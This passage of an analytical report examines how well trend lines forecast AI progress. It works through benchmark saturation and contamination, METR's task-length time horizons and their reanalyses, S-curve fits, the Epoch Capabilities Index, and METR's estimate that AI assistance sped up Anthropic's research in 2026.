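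Anthropic had reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was still about the best result in January. The forecast was therefore about six points too high, a small error for a year's extrapolation. But scores near the top of the scale no longer measured ability well. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in models' training data.

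That comes to 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the problems and wrote only correct solutions could fail all 82 and score 84 per cent. Predicting when models would reach 90 per cent therefore partly meant predicting how well they would remember the answers. OpenAI had earlier dropped another benchmark, BIG-Bench, from its GPT-4 results after finding that parts of it had accidentally been included in the training data.

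The same forecast gave a much wider range for Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. Its central date for a score of 90 per cent was December 2026, with a 95 per cent range from April 2026 to April 2029. The range extends much further on the late side because an S-curve flattens near the top, where a small error in the score causes a large error in the date.

### How quickly the newest tests filled up

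Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Developers of newer tests tried to make them harder to saturate. Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days to solve, and a guess has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right.

The best score on FrontierMath was 2 per cent until the end of 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of 24 per cent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 that people had made before the announcement. The score is somewhat less informative because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and could see most of the problems.

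Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5 per cent, or two or three of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, after which Tier 4 had 43 problems.

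An S-curve through those two scores takes about nine months to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The same calculation gives four months for ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of these environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5 per cent at the test's release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

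There was only one score in March, so nobody could have drawn a trend line. By late July there were two. A straight line through them gives about 40 per cent for 3 September, while an S-curve gives between 60 and 66 per cent, depending on the exact date in March. The S-curve forecast was close to the actual score, but it covered only six weeks.

Even that success depends on the choice of harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The 62.7 per cent score comes from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. The S-curve based on the two earlier scores would have reached 95 per cent in early November. A forecaster who had not specified the harness could therefore have been either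 two months early or two months late.

Scores near zero are little help in estimating dates because very different models get the same result. A model that fails all of 100 ten-step problems could still have a true success rate as high as 3 per cent and an accuracy per step of anything up to 70 per cent. In the invented series above, that range covers seven years of progress.

A few early successes barely help with forecasting, because one lucky answer can change the predicted date so much. Suppose the best model solves one problem out of 50 in the first year and two in the second. An S-curve through those scores reaches 50 per cent four and a half years after the second score. If the model solves three in the second year, the curve reaches 50 per cent two years sooner, in less than two and a half years.

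Saturation has the same effect. Near the ceiling, differences between scores come mostly from faulty questions and chance. On the corrected Tier 4, each problem is worth 2.3 points, and any improvement in mathematical ability after September 2026 could add at most about one problem to GPT-6 Astra's first score.

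## The length of task that AI systems can complete

In 2025 the nonprofit METR proposed measuring AI models by their time horizon, which, unlike a test score, has no upper limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

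Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so they suit a trend line well. But growth sped up around 2024, and extending the older and newer slopes gives dates almost two years apart for when a model will first complete a month of work.

### From human working times to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses a set of 170 tasks, nearly all from software work. One of them, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

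METR first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security on the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on researchers' estimates.

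Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50 per cent. The fit gives the h and β that best match the model's record.

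Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and succeeds on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks. Then β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86, and every fivefold increase in task length divides the odds of success by four.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 14% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent range of 166 to 240 days.

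Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would raise the line without changing its slope.

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for much practical work, so METR also reports 80 per cent horizons. In the 2025 paper, these were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the curve used to estimate both horizons has too few adjustable parameters to fit its top and bottom separately (METR, 2026). If a model starts to solve more very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, which can lower the model's 80 per cent horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks.

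Part of the growth came from models recovering better from mistakes. In a sample of failed attempts, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes.

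The table draws on that update, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
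| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours or more |

The horizon grew 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That is 7.5 doublings in just under three years, or one every 141 days.

The last rows are much less certain than the others. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy". To measure a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and by 2026 it had few left. The 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's figure is exactly right, that range puts the doubling time between the two models anywhere from 43 to 319 days.

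Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what METR's task suite can reliably measure. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) gives its time horizon as roughly 16 hours, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats anything above that as unreliable. The figure is therefore safer to read as a lower limit.

Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fit. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20 per cent cut delays a forecast by about a month if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and by more than two months if it doubles every 207 days.

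### When a model could do a month of work

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of full-time work, or 167 hours, as their threshold, and forecast that models would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The calculation is easy to repeat from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025:

doublings needed = log₂(167 × 60 / 214) = log₂ 46.8 = 5.5

The wait in days is the unrounded figure, 5.55, multiplied by the doubling time. METR's January data give several doubling times, depending on where the line starts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the four-month figure for the original chart. The right-hand column shows each line's prediction, starting from GPT-5, for the release of Opus 4.6 six months later.

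| Models on the line | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours | Prediction for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | Late September 2028 | 6.6 hours |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | End of July 2028 | 6.8 hours |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | Early August 2027 | 9.3 hours |
| Newsroom America's figure | 4 months | Mid-June 2027 | 10.0 hours |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | Mid-December 2026 | 14.7 hours |

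Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon falls between the predictions of the two fastest lines, but its margin of error includes all five predictions. Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence. METR tested it in March 2026 and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. For that date, the 207-day line predicted about 7.5 hours, less than half as long, and the 89-day line predicted about 20.

That doesn't establish that the fastest line would hold until December. On 20 November, the fastest line stood at 139 hours and the 207-day line at 17 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's capability index into task lengths instead of testing the models on tasks. If his estimate refers to a 50 per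 cent success rate, the horizon had doubled about every 143 days since GPT-5 and at that rate would reach 167 hours in the autumn of 2027. That is a year earlier than the old trend implied and ten months later than the fastest one.

In mid-January 2026 Cotra, who had by then joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Within two months, after seeing Opus 4.6, she thought even 24 hours was much too low.

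The choice of success rate can change the forecast date for month-long tasks as much as the choice of slope. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at about four hours. Reaching a month of work would take another 5.4 doublings, which gives a date of summer 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or spring 2029 if it doubles every 207 days. An employer who needs a model to succeed 95 per cent of the time can't make this forecast, because METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates.

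### An S-curve through the same data

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fitted an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted the curve to the horizon itself rather than its logarithm:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and timing. Growth speeds up until h reaches half of γ, the inflection point, and slows down afterwards. METR had reported that an S-curve would not bend until far in the future. Ge and colleagues, using 15 leading models released up to November 2025, put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past.

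An inflection point on 6 June 2025 implies that the curve levels off at a little under three and a half hours. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's horizons at the time as 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes for 6 June, and the ceiling is twice the height at the inflection point.

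The S-curve matched the data closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling the same weight at any length, while Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes. On their measure, overstating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 30 adds an error of only about a minute. The latest few models therefore largely determine the curve's shape. The S-curve also has one more adjustable number than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't directly comparable.

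New models soon passed the ceiling. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours by mid-January, but it was not among the 15 models. Opus 4.6 followed, with a central estimate three and a half times the ceiling. Part of that gap arose because METR had changed its task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 56 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.4 hours, just above the lower end of Opus 4.6's range. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more leaves little doubt that this curve was wrong.

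The more interesting argument in the paper survives. Ge and colleagues also tried a model in which total ability is the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The fit put the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. A product of several S-curves, spaced out in time, provably grows roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this account, METR's straight line is a forecast that new methods will keep arriving in time to replace those whose gains level off.

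Both views predict that the horizon would rise smoothly through the switch to reasoning models, so the smooth rise can't show which is correct. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss after February 2026 is evidence against the claim that base models stopped improving in 2024. But an S-curve keeps rising for some time after its inflection point, so if progress in reasoning began to slow in June 2026, the slowdown might not be obvious until 2027.

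Nobody fitting such a curve to data from before the bend can tell with much confidence where it will level off, as Finnveden found with GPT-3's test scores. Ge and colleagues say their work shows that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they don't firmly predict a plateau. Their conclusion is defensible, although their own curve turned out to be more fragile than the exponential.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

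Astral Codex Ten offers a rule for a forecaster who sees a trend but has no theory of when it will end: expect it to last, on average, as long again as it has lasted already. The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose the forecaster comes across the trend at a random moment, when a fraction f of its total life has passed. The remaining time divided by the elapsed time is (1 − f) / f. This ratio is greater than x whenever f is less than 1 / (1 + x), and f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so

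chance that the trend lasts at least x times its present age = 1 / (1 + x)

For x = 1 the chance is one half, so "on average" must mean the median. The mean is infinite, because a few trends are observed very early in a long life.

The faster growth in time horizons began around the start of 2024 and had lasted nearly three years by November 2026. Under the rule, it has an even chance of lasting until late 2029 and a one in four chance of ending within a year. If the rule is applied to the whole series since 2019, the trend has an even chance of lasting until about 2034. The rule doesn't determine which of these is "the trend", so the forecaster has to decide.

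Earlier trends allow a rough test. To avoid picking a moment with hindsight, the table takes the date on which somebody published each trend.

| Trend and date of publication | Age when published | How much longer it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip double yearly, 1965 | 6 years | About 10 years |
| Internet traffic doubles every 100 days, 1998 | 3 years | Already over |
| Training compute doubles every 3.4 months, 2018 | 6 years | Little or no time |
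| Compute of large-scale systems doubles every 9.9 months, 2022 | 6 years | About a year, then faster growth |
| Time horizon doubles every 207 days, 2025 | 6 years | Already giving way to faster growth |

Of the five famous trends, only Moore's continued for longer after publication than it had run before, whereas the rule predicts that about half should. Five cases can't refute the rule, because even if it were exactly right, there would be one success or none 19 per cent of the time. But most of the trends that fell short had ended, or were about to end, when their discoverers published them. The rule assumes that the trend is still running, and a forecaster can't be sure of that, because a change of slope becomes visible only after several new points.

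Two of the trends in the table ended because growth sped up. In both cases the old line gave a bad central forecast, but it still gave a usable latest date for reaching any later threshold, which is often what a cautious planner wants.

### What two reanalyses found

METR's curve assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f, the same for every model, and let the results determine its shape:

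log odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability. The function rose almost steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

When a model's success rate barely falls as tasks get longer, a small improvement can make its horizon much longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 50 per cent of 2-minute tasks and 46 per cent of 30-minute tasks, so its horizon is 2 minutes. If its success rate then rises by four percentage points at every length, its horizon becomes 30 minutes. That counts as 3.9 doublings, or more than two years of progress at the old rate.

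Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on results left out of the fit, and the models predicted success better overall than METR's approach did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, since release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons.

This result suggests that the recent acceleration in ability was probably larger than the horizons show. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40, crossing the flat part of the scale and doubling about every 190 days. From o1 to Opus 4.6, on the steeper part, it doubled about every 102 days. The later doublings were faster, and if each also required more real improvement than the earlier ones, the doubling times understate how much ability sped up. This comparison uses only three models, and the horizon of one is very uncertain, so the size of the effect is a guess.

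METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it comes from about four attempts or, for 29 per cent of tasks in the larger suite, from an expert's estimate. Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

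An error by the same factor at every task length moves the line up or down without changing its slope, as the choice of tasks does. It still shifts the forecast date, because the threshold stays at 167 hours. An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by three and a half months if the doubling time is 89 days and by eight months if it is 207 days. The starting level therefore matters less than the choice of slope, which moved the forecast by more than 21 months.

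METR's method also discards failed human attempts. People who fail would often have needed longer than those who succeed, so leaving out their attempts makes hard tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that including these attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

The way METR assigned tasks to people could still have biased the slope. If it gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easier ones. Recent models' true horizons would then be longer than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

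### Which people and which tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measurement provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and that its tasks are too artificial. A program can mark every answer, the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and few of them have limited resources or heavy penalties for mistakes.

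Kwa and colleagues had raised the same concerns and tested some of those concerns themselves. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as quickly on them as on tidier ones. This supports using the slope outside the original suite, at least for moderately messy work. Witkin's objection is mainly about jobs far messier than any METR tested, and this result does not cover those.

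The choice of people to time had a larger effect. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. A month of work for a maintainer is therefore 2.3 to 4.2 doublings beyond a month of work for a contractor. That adds 7 to 12 months to the forecast if each doubling takes 89 days, and 16 to 28 months if it takes 207.

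Different software tests also give different slopes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, horizons doubled about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on METR's own tasks among 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's time estimates for easier problems understate how long outside contractors would take, which would make progress look faster than it was.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

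On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new suite, TH2, whose tasks are much longer than those Claude Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. This is further evidence against an early plateau, though it applies best to tasks whose results a program can check.

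Timing people becomes much harder as tasks get longer. Timing four people on each of just four month-long tasks would take 2,672 hours, more than all the human attempts in the 2025 paper combined. The new suite therefore relies on estimates of how long its longest tasks would take a person. Errors in those estimates need not change the doubling time if they are by the same factor at every length, but experts may well misjudge a month of work by a different factor from an hour of work.

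METR also added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A likely reason is the way developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which a computer can supply quickly for a program or a mathematical answer. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and experts may still disagree about the result. A horizon measured on programming tasks can therefore grow quickly while the ability to choose a good project improves much less. OpenAI's internal records also show lower success on real research work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours in October.

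The models' judgment improved over the year. METR rated the best models of late 2025 "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR's staff would presumably require more of a design before using it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

A forecaster can't use those two ratings to project a date. The ratings have no unit, so nobody can say how many such steps separate a borderline design from a useful one, or whether the next step will take as long as the last. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

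## A combined capability index and its changes of slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, so it keeps rising after scores on any single test have reached their ceiling. Its trend has been nearly straight for long stretches, but it became steeper in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models were released. In November 2026 METR reported a second speed-up, but only at Anthropic and based largely on evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

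### How the index compares models that took different tests

Ho and colleagues give each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. A logistic function links them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

In the invented example below, both tests have a steepness of 0.1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 100.

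| Model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 100 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| New | Not tested | 73% | 140 |

The middle model scores 88 per cent on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test, at 120. It scores 27 per cent on the hard test, which puts it ten points below that test, so the hard test has a difficulty of 130. The new model scores 73 per cent on the hard test, which puts it ten points above the test, at 140. It is therefore 40 points ahead of the old model, although the two never took the same test. Only the middle model links the two tests, so an error in either of its scores would change the gap.

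For the real calculation, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer searched for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduced those scores. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force ability to rise steadily over time.

The formula doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. For instance, adding ten to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150 fixes the ECI's scale.

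### The records from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The scores of other models shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data. The table shows selected record-holders in two editions of the index, one with data to December 2025 and a later one from 2026.

| Model | Released | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
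| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | – | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162.5 |

GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026.

The early scores are much less certain than the later ones. In the earlier edition, GPT-4's margin of error spans 18 points (114.6 to 132.7), while Gemini 3 Pro's spans seven. The slope of a line through the first few records is therefore very uncertain.

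### Reasoning models and the change of 2024

Epoch AI found that the record score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Ho and colleagues found almost the same speed-up, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. Time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024.

A fitted change of slope is weak evidence by itself. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But when they simulated steady growth, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average. The change in the real data, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of their threshold of two.

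Reasoning models are a plausible cause. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, so these models can try an approach, correct mistakes and start again in their written steps. They can also improve their answers to hard questions by writing for longer, which uses more computing power per answer.

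Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. It is odd that the bend comes five months before the first reasoning model. However, reasoning models also started from a higher level. In September 2024 o1-mini scored 136.6, and the best model of the older kind, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7. Extended backwards, the two lines meet

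(136.6 − 132.7) / (14 − 6) = 0.49 years

earlier, in March 2024. A fit that uses two connected lines can't show a jump, so it would put the bend near that date even if nothing changed until September.

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions of later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

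Separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models gave the best fit across the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the test couldn't settle how fast future growth would be. A forecaster in early 2024 also couldn't have used the two-line fit, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit a line to.

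A fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

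### When the index would have reached 150

Ho and colleagues tested how a forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have done by extending the trend in the records up to that point. The extended trend slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They deliberately chose the worst moment for a forecast, just before reasoning models arrived, and every later record-holder in their data was a reasoning model. An error this small is a good result for a straight line fitted to data from before the largest change of method in the series.

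Dates are much more sensitive to the slope. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out 1.17 years apart, and in the earlier edition their scores differ by 2.53 points, a rise of 2.17 points a year. From GPT-4o's score of 128.33, the line takes

(150 − 128.33) / 2.17 = 10.0 years

and reaches 150 in May 2034. GPT-5 reached it in August 2025.

The next table repeats the calculation with other slopes. The later rate, between o1-mini and Gemini 3 Pro, is about 15 points a year, and the last slope in the table is half that.

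| Line | Points a year | Reaches 150 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.2 | May 2034 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | Mid-2030 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 4.5 | Early 2029 |
| Half the later rate, starting from GPT-4o | 7.5 | April 2027 |

The forecasts are between 20 months and almost nine years late. The first forecast is the latest mainly because it starts from GPT-4, which was far ahead of its competitors and kept the record for nearly a year. Waiting five more weeks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have brought the predicted date forward by almost four years. The last forecast is the most accurate of the four, but nobody could have made it in 2024, because its slope comes from later data. It shows the error that remains after Epoch AI's fit to many models smooths out GPT-4's lead.

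The threshold also depends on hindsight, because a score of 150 means "as good as GPT-5", and nobody could have named that level before GPT-5 existed.

After the slope changed, the new line was a good forecast. Extending it from Gemini 3 Pro at 15 points a year gives about 166 for early September 2026, one point below GPT-6 Astra's score. The later edition's figures give 164, which puts the forecast less than three months late.

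### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, from tests that include internal ones. METR staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At those rates, progress that used to take two years would take 9 to 16 months.

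METR's overall judgement is less precise. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This wider range also reflects doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

METR's guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up is very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. If the contributions are additive, AI assistance supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of about 1.2 without it.

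There is little published evidence for that share. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but several other causes remain possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, one as the most important cause and the other as one of the top two. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae notes that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If researchers write code 12 times faster but wait just as long for an experiment to finish, the experiment takes up most of the project's time.

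Readers can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and help others go faster. METR could still disagree publicly, and it said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

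The estimate also depends partly on three unreleased models that outsiders can't test. METR had scores for these models, whose training finished between July and October. An earlier Anthropic estimate, published with the model Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models.

METR names three reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report's opening. METR may have given too little weight to factors other than AI in Anthropic's research progress. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved more on these than on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like an acceleration. But the estimate could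 soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

### A single step or a steeper line

Data from public models alone are also consistent with Anthropic making a single step with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and otherwise progressing at its old rate. Todd wrote that outsiders thought Mythos was on trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's version appeared to show six months of progress in 2.2 months. At 15 points a year, the extra 3.8 months equal a step of about five points. One reply argued that both claims used the same data from Anthropic. If so, people agreed on the scores but disagreed about how to draw the trend line.

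The choice of trend line made a large difference at the time. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, gives the slopes before and after three possible breaks.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

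The last ratio is so high because the line after the break covers only a short time and ends at Mythos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so the first row is closest to the date METR chose. That row's ratio of 2.0 in the spring is close to the 1.9 that METR found after several more models. If Mythos had been a one-time jump followed by growth at the old rate, the ratio should have fallen as later models were added to the line.

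With the internal models on the chart, a single step is harder to defend, and thezvi considers it impossible. But there could be both a step and a steeper slope. dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate and found that it matched METR's chart quite well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, raised the multiple to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, but warns that the margins of error are large enough for the pattern to be noise.

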